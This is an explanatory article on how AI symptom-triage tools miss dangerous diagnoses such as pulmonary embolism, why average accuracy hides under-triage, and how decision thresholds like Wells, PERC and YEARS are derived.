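# Missed must-not-miss diagnoses in AI symptom triage

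## What is a must-not-miss diagnosis, and how can triage software miss one?

A must-not-miss, or "cannot-miss", diagnosis is a condition that a clinician has to consider and exclude even when it is unlikely, because missing it can cause death or lasting harm that prompt treatment could prevent. The idea matters most in triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Websites, phone apps and chatbots now do part of that sorting. They take a description of symptoms and return possible causes, a recommended level of care, or both. Most people who report chest pain to such a program have something minor, but a few have a disease that could kill them within days.

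A must-not-miss diagnosis is a condition that can cause death or permanent disability within hours or days and has a treatment that works if it starts in time. Treatability matters because finding an untreatable disease a day earlier changes little for the patient. Cancers are a borderline case. Delay does harm there too, but usually over weeks or months, and triage lists tend to leave them out.

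### Pulmonary embolism and acute coronary syndrome

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs. It typically starts in a deep vein of the leg or pelvis (Kohli, 2026, *First AHA/ACC acute pulmonary embolism guideline*). The clot breaks loose, passes through the right side of the heart and lodges where the lung arteries narrow. Blood cannot get past it to pick up oxygen. The right side of the heart, which normally pumps at low pressure, has to push against the obstruction. If it fails, the circulation collapses. *Prognostic Value and Sex-Related Differences in Chest Pain*, a 2026 cohort study, identifies acute right heart failure as a critical determinant of early death.

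Patients with a pulmonary embolism report breathlessness that starts suddenly or gets worse, chest pain, fainting or coughing up blood, according to the review *Advancements in Pulmonary Embolism Management*. The pain is often sharp and gets worse with each breath in. A strained chest muscle, a chest infection, pleurisy (inflammation of the lining of the lungs) or a panic attack can feel much the same. According to the cohort study, roughly 50% to 70% of patients have chest pain, so many have none. Doctors who examine patients in person also misdiagnose it. Chor (2025), in *Pulmonary Embolism in a Patient With Undifferentiated Dyspnoea*, described a 76-year-old man with three days of worsening breathlessness and a dull ache on the right side of his chest. The first provisional diagnosis was heart failure, but blood tests and a scan then showed clots in both lungs.

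Telling the clot from the strained muscle takes history as well as tests. Recent surgery, long immobility, cancer, an earlier clot and a swollen calf all raise the probability, and doctors can combine such facts in a points system, the Wells score. *I Can't Find Anything Wrong*, a 2014 interview study of French family doctors, sets out the sequence. At 4 points or fewer the doctor orders a D-dimer, a blood test for fragments of dissolving clot, and a negative result makes an embolism very unlikely. Above 4 points the patient goes to hospital for imaging, usually a CT scan of the lung arteries. (The doctors in the study did not in fact use the score. The rapid form of the blood test is not widespread in France.)

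Without treatment, 20% to 35% of patients with pulmonary embolism die, compared with 2% to 10% with timely diagnosis, according to *Diagnostic Performance of Quantitative Computed Tomography Pulmonary Angiography Parameters*. Treatment usually means anticoagulants, drugs that stop the clot from growing. These death rates are averages across cases that vary widely in severity. The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Acute Pulmonary Embolism* sorts patients into five categories, A to E. Patients in category B have symptoms but a low severity score, and many of them need no hospital stay and do well on tablets, according to Endovascular Today's *The 2026 AHA/ACC Guideline for the Management of Acute Pulmonary Embolism*.

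Acute coronary syndrome is a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle. Typically a fatty deposit in the wall of a coronary artery ruptures, a clot forms on it, and the artery narrows or closes. The condition is called a heart attack if muscle dies and unstable angina if it does not. People describe tightness, heaviness, squeezing or gripping in the chest, the words that *Patterns of acute chest pain at two tertiary centres in Accra, Ghana* used to recruit its patients. Acid reflux, a sore chest wall and anxiety can cause pain that people describe in the same words. A 2013 primer for trainees, *Cognitive schemes and strategies in diagnostic and therapeutic decision making*, describes the textbook patient as a middle-aged smoker with central chest pain that spreads to the left arm. Many patients do not fit this description, and some have only breathlessness or nausea.

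Two tests can confirm or rule out most suspected heart attacks. An electrocardiogram (ECG) traces the heart's electrical activity, and a troponin test detects a protein that leaks into the blood from damaged heart muscle. Treatment restores blood flow to the heart, and it helps less with every minute of delay. *The potential of virtual triage AI to improve early detection* (2024), a paper from the symptom-checker company Infermedica, cites a 7.5% rise in one-year mortality for every 30 minutes that treatment is delayed.

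Other diagnoses usually classed as must-not-miss are aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery), subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), sepsis (organ damage from the body's response to an infection), meningitis (inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord) and ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy outside the womb, which can rupture and bleed).

### Who draws up the lists

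Individual teachers publish lists of must-not-miss diagnoses, and panels of clinicians vote on them, often by the Delphi method, in which experts rate items anonymously over several rounds. No single authority keeps a register. In *Lists of potential diagnoses that final-year medical students need to consider*, Urushibara-Miyachi, Kikukawa and colleagues (2021) put candidate diagnoses for 37 symptoms and signs to 23 Japanese doctors who teach clinical reasoning. They noted that no international consensus on such lists existed. In *Towards enhanced telephone triage for chest pain*, Alotaibi, Body and colleagues (2021) asked British emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics how urgently each cause of chest pain needs an ambulance. They invited 20 experts, and 10 completed the final round.

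The table compares the two panels' answers on chest pain with the lists of two emergency physicians, from *Achieving Quality in Clinical Decision Making* (Croskerry, 2002) and *How to think like an emergency care provider* (Al-Azri, 2020). Percentages show the share of a panel in favour.

| Condition | Croskerry | Al-Azri | Urushibara-Miyachi and colleagues | Alotaibi and colleagues, fastest ambulance |
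|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute coronary syndrome | Yes | Yes | 100% | Only the gravest heart attacks (90%) |
| Aortic dissection | Yes | Yes | 100% | 90% |
| Pulmonary embolism | No | Yes | 95% | Only with shock (100%) |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | Tension type only | Yes | 100% | Tension type only (100%) |
| Pericarditis (inflamed heart lining) | Yes | Yes | 75%, on a secondary list | No |
| Rupture of the gullet | No | Yes | No | 80% |

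The lists agree closely on aortic dissection and the worst heart attacks, but less on other diagnoses. They differ partly because they serve different purposes. The Japanese panel also voted for panic disorder, at 91%, because it was choosing what a student should think of, dangerous or not. Croskerry gave five examples rather than a complete list, and elsewhere in the same article treats pulmonary embolism as a worst case. The British panel's split over pulmonary embolism is more substantive. Its members agreed unanimously that a clot with shock needs an ambulance within seven minutes, but reached no consensus on a clot that strains the heart without shock, or on "any" clot. This disagreement is reasonable, since many patients with small clots go home on tablets. It also means that two evaluators can run the same software on the same patients and count different numbers of misses.

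### Thinking of the worst case first

Emergency doctors start with the dangerous explanations for a complaint rather than the most likely one, a habit Croskerry named "rule out worst-case scenario." For each common complaint, the doctor keeps a mental list of five or so dangerous diagnoses and excludes them before deciding where the patient should go. Al-Azri puts this step before the search for the actual diagnosis, so that the doctor deals with threats to life first. A doctor may think a pulled muscle is twenty times as likely as a clot and still order the blood test, because a missed clot can be fatal and an unnecessary test takes only an hour or two.

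Croskerry acknowledged that this popular habit errs on the side of caution, depends on which cases a doctor happens to remember, and can waste resources. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care*, a paper of October 2026, recommends asking "what diagnosis must I not miss?" but says nobody has yet shown how much the question alone reduces diagnostic error.

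*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 795,000 Americans a year die or suffer permanent disability after a missed or delayed diagnosis, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. About 371,000 of them die. For each of 15 diseases, the researchers multiplied the number of new cases a year by the share that clinicians miss at first and by the share of those misses that lead to serious harm. For example, clinicians miss 17.5% of the 952,000 strokes a year, and 9.8% of all stroke patients, or about 94,000 people, suffer serious harm as a result.

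Infections account for 34.0% of the national total, vascular events such as strokes and clots for 28.6%, and cancers for 13.2%, which makes 75.8% together. The researchers assumed this combined share based on earlier clinical studies, and divided by it to get from the three groups to all diseases. The harm rates are also uncertain because they use severity weights from malpractice claims, as are the case counts, since a stricter way of counting hospital diagnoses lowers the total to 549,000. Newman-Toker and colleagues say it is uncertain how many of these patients an earlier diagnosis would have saved.

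A related federal review estimated that misdiagnosis in US emergency departments seriously harms about 370,000 patients a year. A group of emergency physicians' organisations accused the review of "misleading, incomplete, and erroneous conclusions", Springston reported in *Several Groups 'Deeply Concerned' About AHRQ's ED Diagnostics Report*. The review based its overall rates on three studies from Canada, Spain and Switzerland with 1,758 patients in total, which is weak support for a national estimate. The reviewers replied that their death rate agrees with autopsy studies, according to Relias Media's *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates*. The estimate of 795,000 does not use those overall rates, but it takes the miss rates for five diseases from the same review.

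For triage software, the miss rates for individual diseases are more informative than the total. Newman-Toker and colleagues report that clinicians miss 1.5% of heart attacks, 9.9% of sepsis cases, 20.4% of clots in the veins and lungs, 25.6% of meningitis and encephalitis cases, and 35.6% of aortic aneurysms and dissections. The rate for heart attack is probably low largely because emergency departments routinely use the ECG and the troponin test for chest pain, neither of which is available to a program that works only from a description.

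### Kinds of triage software

Rule-based symptom checkers take the user through a tree of questions that clinicians wrote in advance. For example, a user who reports chest pain, and then reports that it spreads to the arm or jaw, gets advice to call an ambulance. Telephone triage protocols work similarly, with a person reading out the questions. Anyone can inspect every path through the tree, but it contains only the questions its writers thought of.

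Probabilistic symptom checkers update the probability of each disease after every answer. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by how much more common the answer is among people with the disease than among people without it. If the odds of pulmonary embolism start at 1 to 99, and the user reports a symptom five times as common in people with the disease, the odds become 5 to 99, a probability of about 5%. The program uses these probabilities to choose its next question. Infermedica's Symptomate covers over 800 diseases, 1,500 symptoms and 200 risk factors, and ends by recommending self-care, an outpatient visit or emergency care. The company designs it to send too many people to hospital rather than too few, and says about 13% of its emergency recommendations are unnecessary.

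Infermedica's paper also shows what such a program could achieve if it worked. Symptomate ranked heart attack first, with a probability of at least 90%, for 2,189 users who had already said what care they planned to seek. Only 10% of them had intended to seek emergency care. For pulmonary embolism, the figure was 18% of 526 users. Nobody followed up with these users, so the figures cover everyone the software judged to be in danger, including some who will have had nothing serious.

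Developers build machine-learning triage for emergency departments by fitting a model to records of past visits. The model relates age, complaint, pulse, blood pressure and similar data to outcomes such as admission or intensive care, and gives the triage nurse a predicted urgency for each new patient. It uses measurements that a phone app lacks, and a professional sees the patient in any case. Its weakness is that the records can hide missed diagnoses. If a doctor sent a patient home with an undetected clot, and the patient returned to a different hospital, the first hospital's data may show a low-urgency visit that ended well.

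Chatbots built on large language models accept and produce free text. Developers train these models on huge amounts of writing to predict what comes next, then tune them to be helpful. A general chatbot has no fixed list of questions and no explicit table of disease probabilities. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes uses ranging from search results and symptom checkers to decision support for clinicians and triage with little or no clinician involvement. The paper warns about triage without a clinician, which it treats as a series of decisions in which one catastrophic miss outweighs many false alarms.

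### The terms of a test

Anyone who tests triage software needs a reference standard, the diagnosis or triage level that the test treats as correct. It can come from expert judgement, from guidelines or from what later happened to the patient. *Rationale and design of a cohort study evaluating triage*, the protocol of a Dutch study of chest-pain calls, uses the patient's actual outcome, whereas the triage system under study is based on expert opinion. The choice of standard can change whether a decision counts as correct. Alotaibi and colleagues report that fewer than 20% of people admitted to hospital on suspicion of acute coronary syndrome turn out to have it. Most of those admissions look unnecessary when judged by outcome, but experts who saw only what the admitting doctor knew might well approve them.

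Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the reference standard calls for, and over-triage means advising more. Over-triage ties up ambulances and crowds emergency departments, which endangers other patients. Alotaibi and colleagues report that some telephone systems over-triage more than 70% of chest pain cases, and they found no agreement on how much of either error is acceptable.

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the system flags, and the miss rate is one minus sensitivity. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the system does not flag. Suppose 1,000 people report chest pain and 20 of them have a pulmonary embolism. A system that flags 18 of the 20 has a sensitivity of 90% and a miss rate of 10%. If it also flags 294 of the other 980, its specificity is 70%, and it sends 312 people to hospital, 18 of whom have an embolism.

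Raising one of these figures usually lowers the other. *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage*, a prospective Dutch study, tested two simple scoring rules on chest-pain calls. Both had higher specificity than the existing protocol but missed more patients. The study favoured the protocol on the grounds that a missed urgent case carries more risk than a false alarm.

### Four ways to miss the same patient

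A hypothetical 38-year-old woman had a knee operation three weeks ago. Since yesterday she has had a sharp pain on the right side of her chest when she breathes in. She is a little short of breath on the stairs, and her left calf is swollen and sore. She thinks she strained a muscle lifting her son, but she has a pulmonary embolism and needs to be in an emergency department today.

The software may never ask for the decisive fact. She types that her chest hurts when she breathes in and that she has probably pulled something. She does not mention her knee because it seems unrelated. The program asks how bad the pain is and whether she has a fever, then suggests muscle strain and rest at home, which fits what she told it. But in the Wells score, a swollen, tender calf counts 3 points and surgery in the past four weeks counts 1.5, and her total of 4.5 would send her straight to a scan. Without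 those two facts, she scores zero. Sivanathan and colleagues give a similar case, also illustrative, in which a 41-year-old woman tells a chatbot that she has had a headache since the day before. She does not mention that the pain peaked within seconds, a classic red flag for subarachnoid haemorrhage, and the chatbot does not ask.

Even if she reports everything, including the calf and knee, the program can still omit pulmonary embolism and return muscle strain, pleurisy and chest infection. A symptom checker cannot name a disease that is missing from its catalogue. *Diagnostic Performance, Triage Safety, and Usability of a Clinical Decision Support System*, a 2023 study of a hospital tool with over 500 conditions, notes that rare ones are hard to include. Pulmonary embolism is common enough to be in any serious catalogue, so the likelier cause in her case is a poor match between her answers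 and the stored description of the disease. Language models have no catalogue, and their omissions vary from case to case. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a 2026 study in African primary care, found major reasoning gaps or misleading information in 24 outputs (1.6%). In one, the model failed to suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen. Without that test, a clinician could overlook an ectopic pregnancy.

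Downranking is harder to spot. Pulmonary embolism appears seventh on her list, with a probability of 3%. If the software bases its advice on the top condition, the embolism doesn't affect that advice, and if the screen shows only the first five conditions, she never sees it. The error lies as much in how the software turns the list into advice as in the probability estimate. A doctor would act on even a small probability of a clot, although muscle strain may well be the most common cause of pain on breathing in.

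Finally, the program may name the condition but advise waiting. It tells her that a blood clot in the lung is possible and that she should see her family doctor if the pain has not gone in a few days. Similarly, in the headache case of Sivanathan and colleagues, the chatbot, when prompted, includes subarachnoid haemorrhage among the possibilities but assigns the woman to routine follow-up. Advice to wait can be sound when the danger is remote and the advice includes safety-netting, which means telling the patient which changes should make her seek urgent care, and how quickly. But the woman with the possible clot has a swollen calf and has recently had an operation, so the danger is not remote, and she already has the symptoms that such a warning would list. A test that scored only the list of diagnoses would mark this answer correct. A test that supplied the whole history in writing, including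 the knee operation, could not show whether the program would have asked about it.

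## Why does average accuracy hide missed dangerous diagnoses?

Accuracy is the share of cases in which a system's answer matches the reference standard. Every case counts equally, so if nearly all the cases in a test are harmless, they determine nearly all of the score.

### Ten thousand people with chest pain

In this invented example, 10,000 people report chest pain to a symptom checker. Of these, 100 have a pulmonary embolism, 200 have an acute coronary syndrome, and 9,700 have something that can wait. System A tells everyone that the cause is harmless. System B flags 95% of the dangerous cases and correctly clears 80% of the rest. System C sends everyone to hospital.

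| System | Dangerous cases missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 0 | 97% |
| B | 15 | 1,940 | 80% |
| C | 0 | 9,700 | 3% |

A has the highest accuracy, although it gives everyone the same advice. B catches 285 people whom A sends home, but it also causes 1,940 unnecessary trips to hospital, or about 6.8 false alarms for each extra person caught (1,940 / 285). If one miss does more harm than 6.8 false alarms, B is the better system.

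The example is realistic for heart disease but less so for pulmonary embolism. *Causes of chest pain in primary care* (Haasenritter, Biroga and colleagues, 2015) found acute coronary syndrome in 1.5% to 3.6% of patients who saw a general practitioner about chest pain. *Chest Pain is Common but Actual Severity is Rare* (Fernandez, 2016) reported 5.1% in US emergency departments, where pulmonary embolism, aortic dissection and two other life-threatening causes together accounted for less than 0.4%. The example's 1% embolism rate is therefore probably too high, but a lower rate would only raise A's score.

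Real systems show a milder version of the same problem. In *AcuityBench*, Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models 527 cases with a clear correct urgency and asked them to choose among four levels, from monitoring at home to the emergency department. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro were similarly accurate, at 78.0% and 79.3%, but GPT-5-mini under-triaged 16.5% of the cases (about 87) and Gemini only 2.5% (about 13). Gemini's errors were mostly over-triage. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.7 at 85.3%, under-triaged 7.1%, nearly three times Gemini's rate. A buyer who wanted to avoid under-triage but compared only accuracy scores would therefore have chosen Claude over Gemini, though all three models have since been superseded.

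### The most probable diagnosis and the least harmful action

Many diagnostic programs put the most probable condition first. If x is everything known about the patient and d is a possible condition, the rule is:

d* = arg max over d of P(d | x)

In words, pick the condition with the highest probability given the facts. A program that tries to do the least harm has to choose an action, a, and needs to know how much harm H each action does under each condition:

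a* = arg min over a of Σ P(d | x) × H(a, d)

For each action, the program multiplies the probability of every condition by the harm the action would do if the patient had that condition, then adds up the results. It picks the action with the smallest total.

Suppose a 45-year-old man has had a sharp pain on one side of his chest since the morning. The program gives muscle strain a probability of 80%, a chest infection 18% and pulmonary embolism 2%. Assume these probabilities are right, so that 2 in every 100 such men have an embolism. The first rule returns muscle strain, the most probable diagnosis, and the program's advice is to rest. Ranking the embolism last is correct by that standard.

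The second rule needs harms, which are also invented here. Let an unnecessary hospital visit count as 1, a chest infection left at home as 2, and an embolism left at home as 200. The expected harms are:

- Rest at home: 0.80 × 0 + 0.18 × 2 + 0.02 × 200 = 4.36
- Hospital today: 0.80 × 1 + 0.18 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98

He should go to hospital, although a strained muscle is still the program's most probable diagnosis. The choice depends on the harms as well as the probabilities. If staying home with an embolism were given a harm score of only 20, resting would have the lower total, 0.76. The action threshold is the probability of disease at which the two totals are equal.

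Naming the most probable condition is a special case of minimizing expected harm. If every wrong diagnosis does a harm of 1 and the right one does none, the expected harm of naming a condition is one minus its probability, which is smallest for the most probable condition. Ranking systems by accuracy therefore counts all errors as equally bad. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* also criticizes standard benchmarks for treating errors as interchangeable.

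A model trained to maximise accuracy will learn the first rule. Sivanathan and colleagues extend this point to language models, arguing that neither stage of training, predicting text or tuning for helpfulness, accounts for a missed catastrophe being more harmful than a false alarm. That may be too strong. Gemini 2.5 Pro went through both stages and still leaned heavily towards caution, so those stages don't determine how a model trades misses against false alarms. But developers who aim only for accuracy have no reason to get that trade-off right.

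### Who is in the test

A system's accuracy depends on the patients as well as on the system. If p is the share of patients with a dangerous condition, then:

accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity

When 3% of cases are dangerous, accuracy depends almost entirely on specificity. Haasenritter and colleagues note that in studies based mostly in hospitals, a median of 37% of chest-pain patients had an acute coronary syndrome. At that rate, System A's accuracy would fall to 63% and System B's would rise to about 86%. System A is more accurate until about 17% of cases are dangerous. In practice, sensitivity and specificity can also change between settings, because hospital patients tend to have more obvious disease.

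The same arithmetic limits how much a failure on the sickest patients can lower a score. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) tested two configurations of a triage system on 10,030 emergency encounters, of which 1,185 had the most urgent level on a five-level scale. One configuration under-triaged 67.1% of these and the other 85.1%. The second failure rate sounds disastrous, yet it takes only ten percentage points off overall accuracy, because the group makes up just 12% of the encounters. (The standard was the level that hospital staff had recorded, which nobody checked independently, and most of the first configuration's errors were by a single level.)

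Giving each urgency level equal weight in the average helps, but the average can still hide missed dangerous cases. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, tested models on 300 patient messages, of which 48% needed only self-care and 8.7% needed emergency care. Their main measure, macro-F1, scores each of the four urgency levels separately and then averages the scores. Among the four best language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 came first with 0.475 and GPT-4o-mini last with 0.404. But of the 63 messages that needed urgent or emergency care, GPT-4o-mini rated only one as less than urgent, while Haiku rated eight that way. Equal weighting stopped self-care from dominating the average, but it still treated underestimating urgency the same as overestimating it. Both models are small and dated, and the two researchers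 who set the correct answers were not clinicians.

Averages can also make a system look worse than it is. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), accuracy ranged from 42.0% to 71.8%, but the chatbots under-triaged emergencies in only 23 of 415 responses (5.5%), so most of their errors were on less urgent cases. A test with many emergencies can also raise a system's average. Linzmayer and colleagues found the highest average accuracy, 79.4%, on cases from HealthBench, a set of health conversations. Emergencies made up 75.2% of the clear cases in that set, and the models made the fewest errors on emergencies. The average was 61.1% on messages from a Reddit forum, where fewer than a quarter were emergencies. The models ranked in much the same order when the researchers gave the four urgency levels equal weight, so case mix distorted the scores more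 than the ranking.

Some studies exclude dangerous cases before they start. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a clinic trial of AMIE, a conversational diagnostic system, with 100 patients whom triage staff had already judged not to need emergency care. They also discuss a telemedicine study in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of the cases where the system was confident enough and 87.0% of the others. Such screening sensibly protects patients in an early trial, but the resulting accuracy is almost no evidence of how a system handles emergencies.

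### Credit for the right name on the list

Top-k accuracy counts a case as correct if the true diagnosis is among the first k on the list, for example the first five. Most earlier evaluations of language models' diagnosis lists relied mainly on this measure, according to *H-DDx* (2025). Top-k accuracy checks only for the disease the patient turned out to have.

Suppose the woman with the swollen calf and recent knee operation turns out to have a strained muscle. A program that lists strain, pleurisy, chest infection, acid reflux and anxiety is scored as correct. It was right only by luck, because it left out a clot, which her history made a serious possibility. Among the 10,000 people with chest pain, a program that never listed a clot or a heart attack could still reach a top-five accuracy of 97%. Top-five accuracy also doesn't measure the advice given with the list.

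A fairer test judges a list of possible diagnoses by what was known when the decision had to be made. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) takes this approach. It gives the lowest of five marks to a list that leaves out a dangerous condition despite evidence for it, and it does not mark down a defensible list merely because the eventual diagnosis was not first. It also cites a comparison of 21 models whose lists of possible diagnoses were weaker than their final diagnoses, which a score based only on final diagnoses would have hidden.

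*H-DDx* instead proposes partial credit for near misses, based on how close two diseases are in ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. This is fairer to a model that names a closely related disease, but it doesn't measure danger. Stable angina, which comes on with exertion and can usually wait for an appointment, is in the same block of ICD-10 as a heart attack. A program that mistook a heart attack for stable angina would therefore earn partial credit despite being badly wrong about what the patient should do.

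### Averages across different emergencies

Reporting emergencies separately from mild cases solves part of the problem, but the emergency figure is itself an average. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on written cases, including six scenarios that needed the emergency department. The researchers varied details such as the patient's race and sex to get 32 responses to each scenario.

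| Emergency | Under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 of 32 |
| Anaphylaxis (severe allergic reaction) | 0 of 32 |
| Bacterial meningitis | 0 of 32 |
| Aortic dissection | 0 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis (acid build-up from lack of insulin) | 5 of 32 |
| Severe asthma attack | 28 of 32 |

The tool under-triaged the asthma case 88% of the time (28 of 32), but its under-triage rate across all six cases was 17%. The rate was 0% for the first four cases and 52% for the last two. Adding more stroke cases to the test would have lowered the average under-triage rate without helping anyone with asthma. Each case uses variations of a single patient's story, so the asthma result is strong evidence about that story but weak evidence about asthma in general.

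Ruling out one emergency can contribute to a model missing another. In *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave ten open-weight language models the records of real emergency patients with chest pain and released each test result only when a model ordered it. In some of the failed cases, the model treated a negative troponin test, which appeared to exclude acute coronary syndrome, as sufficient and never ordered the CT scan that could have shown a pulmonary embolism or an aortic dissection. The model with the best average score missed 30.2% of the 139 time-critical diagnoses, while the model with the second-best score missed 24.5%. The difference is eight patients and could be chance, but the average scores did not indicate which model was safer.

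Average accuracy can also hide failures within a single disease. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease higher than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In 80% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung, the patient already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, and on these the AUC was 0.94. On X-rays of untreated patients, who were in much more danger, it was 0.77. Nobody had labelled the two groups separately, so the test didn't show the difference until a radiologist reviewed the errors by eye.

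### Why accuracy still matters

False alarms harm people too. System B sends 2,225 people to hospital, and only about one in eight of them has a dangerous condition. Patients admitted needlessly for chest pain face unnecessary tests, infections, falls and blood clots in the veins, as MDedge reported from a study of three American hospitals. Life-threatening events occurred in only 0.06% of patients with normal blood tests for heart damage, according to Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology's *Many in Emergency Department for Chest Pain Do Not Need Admitting* (2015). The researchers whose figures Fernandez reported also doubted that extensive testing is justified for everyone with chest pain. However, both groups of patients had already reached a hospital, and the 0.06% applies only after tests that a symptom checker cannot perform.

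Mistaking a common condition for a dangerous one can also lead to the wrong treatment. In *Diagnostic Agreement between Prehospital Emergency and In-Hospital Physicians*, emergency doctors outside hospital recognised only 27% of chest wall pain cases. They often suspected acute coronary syndrome instead and gave aspirin and heparin, which can cause bleeding.

A triage system with good knowledge of common conditions can identify them directly, not only by ruling out dangerous ones. Haasenritter and colleagues found that chest wall pain accounts for between a quarter and a half of chest pain in general practice. Doctors usually diagnose it by exclusion, but Ronga, Vaucher and colleagues (2012), in *Development and validation of a clinical prediction rule for chest wall syndrome*, used data on 672 patients to build a rule that identifies it from its own features. If such knowledge raised System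 B's specificity from 80% to 90% without lowering its sensitivity, its accuracy would rise to about 90% and its false alarms would halve to 970, while it would still catch the same 285 people.

Minimizing misses without regard to false alarms is also a poor rule. System C catches all 15 dangerous cases that System B misses, but it adds 7,760 false alarms, or about 517 for each extra person caught.

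## How small a chance of a dangerous disease should trigger action?

The probability that should trigger action depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A doctor or developer who puts a number on that ratio can calculate the threshold from it. Anyone who picks a threshold directly has also implicitly chosen a ratio.

### From harms to a threshold

The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published the rule in 1975, for the choice between treating a patient and not treating. Let p be the probability of disease. Count the harm of a false alarm as 1 and the harm of a miss as W. Acting does harm only if the patient is well, so its expected harm is 1 − p. Waiting does harm only if the patient is ill, so its expected harm is p × W. Acting is better when:

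p × W > 1 − p

which rearranges to:

p > 1 / (1 + W)

If a miss is no worse than a false alarm, W is 1 and the threshold is 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad, W is 9 and the threshold is 10%. W can also be calculated from the threshold p, as W = (1 − p) / p. A doctor who acts at 2% therefore treats a miss as 0.98 / 0.02 = 49 times as bad as a false alarm, and one who acts at 1% treats it as 99 times as bad. Among 100 patients who each have a 2% chance of disease, about two are ill and 98 are well, so a doctor who acts on all of them accepts about 49 false alarms for each case found.

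W should count only the harm that acting would prevent. If a disease kills 10 in 100 patients who stay at home and 3 in 100 who get prompt treatment, missing it causes 7 deaths per 100 patients, because the other 3 would have died even with prompt treatment. For a disease with no treatment, W is close to zero, and almost no probability is high enough to justify sending the patient to hospital. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which is lethal and needs quick action, with a suspicious spot on the lung. Doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, but they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for the spot.

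### Adding an imperfect test

Doctors can often test before deciding whether to treat. Pauker and Kassirer added this option in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which uses two thresholds for the probability of disease instead of one. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

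Let t be the harm of the test itself, on the same scale as before. The expected harm of testing is:

p × (1 − sensitivity) × W + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) + t

These terms are the ill patients whom the test misses, the healthy patients whom it wrongly flags, and the harm it does to everyone. Setting the sum equal to the harm of waiting gives the lower threshold, and setting it equal to the harm of treating everyone gives the upper one:

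- Testing threshold = (1 − specificity + t) / (sensitivity × W + 1 − specificity)
- Test-treatment threshold = (specificity − t) / (specificity + (1 − sensitivity) × W)

If W = 49, a hypothetical test with a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 40% and a harm of 0.1 is worth doing when the probability of disease is between 1.5% and 10.5%. If the test's harm rises to 0.3, the range narrows at both ends, to between 1.9% and 3.5%, so the test is useful for fewer patients.

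A test is also useless if neither result would change the decision. A National Academies text gives the example of an exercise test for heart disease, where the probability of disease is 98% after an abnormal result and 76% after a normal one. A doctor who would treat at 76% has no reason to order the test.

### The 2% rule for pulmonary embolism

Jeffrey Kline, an American emergency physician, and colleagues applied this method to pulmonary embolism in *Clinical criteria to prevent unnecessary diagnostic testing in emergency department patients* (2004). They set the testing threshold at 1.8% and later rounded it to 2%. Freund, Rousseau and colleagues explain in *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* (2015) that below this threshold even a D-dimer blood test does more harm than good, because a positive result commits the patient to a CT scan. The 1.8% already includes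 the harms of testing, so W = 49 is only roughly equivalent to it.

Researchers also use 2% as the highest acceptable failure rate, which is the share of cleared patients who turn out to have a clot, usually within three months. Creager, Barnes and colleagues (2026) give this figure in the American Heart Association's guideline on pulmonary embolism. A failure rate is an average, so a group with a 1% rate can include people whose own risk is 3%. The failure rate also differs from the miss rate, which is the share of people with a clot whom the rule clears.

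To decide whom to scan, a doctor first judges how likely a clot is, either from experience or with the Wells score. The score adds points for a swollen calf and for recent surgery or immobility. It also adds 3 points if embolism is more likely than any other diagnosis, 1.5 each for a pulse above 100 and an earlier clot, and 1 each for coughing up blood and cancer.

If the doctor puts the probability below 15%, the Pulmonary Embolism Rule-out Criteria (PERC) apply. The patient must be under 50, with a pulse below 100 and blood oxygen of at least 95%. The patient must also have no bloody cough, oestrogen use, earlier clot, one-sided leg swelling, or surgery or injury that needed hospital care in the past four weeks. If the patient meets all eight criteria, the doctor stops testing.

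Otherwise the doctor orders a D-dimer test. The traditional limit is 500 micrograms per litre, and for patients over 50 many doctors use ten times the patient's age instead. The YEARS algorithm sets the limit at 1,000 if the patient has no signs of a clot in the leg and is not coughing up blood, and if embolism is not the most likely diagnosis. Otherwise it sets the limit at 500. Patients with a result above the limit get a CT scan. Patients whose probability of embolism exceeds 50% go straight to the scan.

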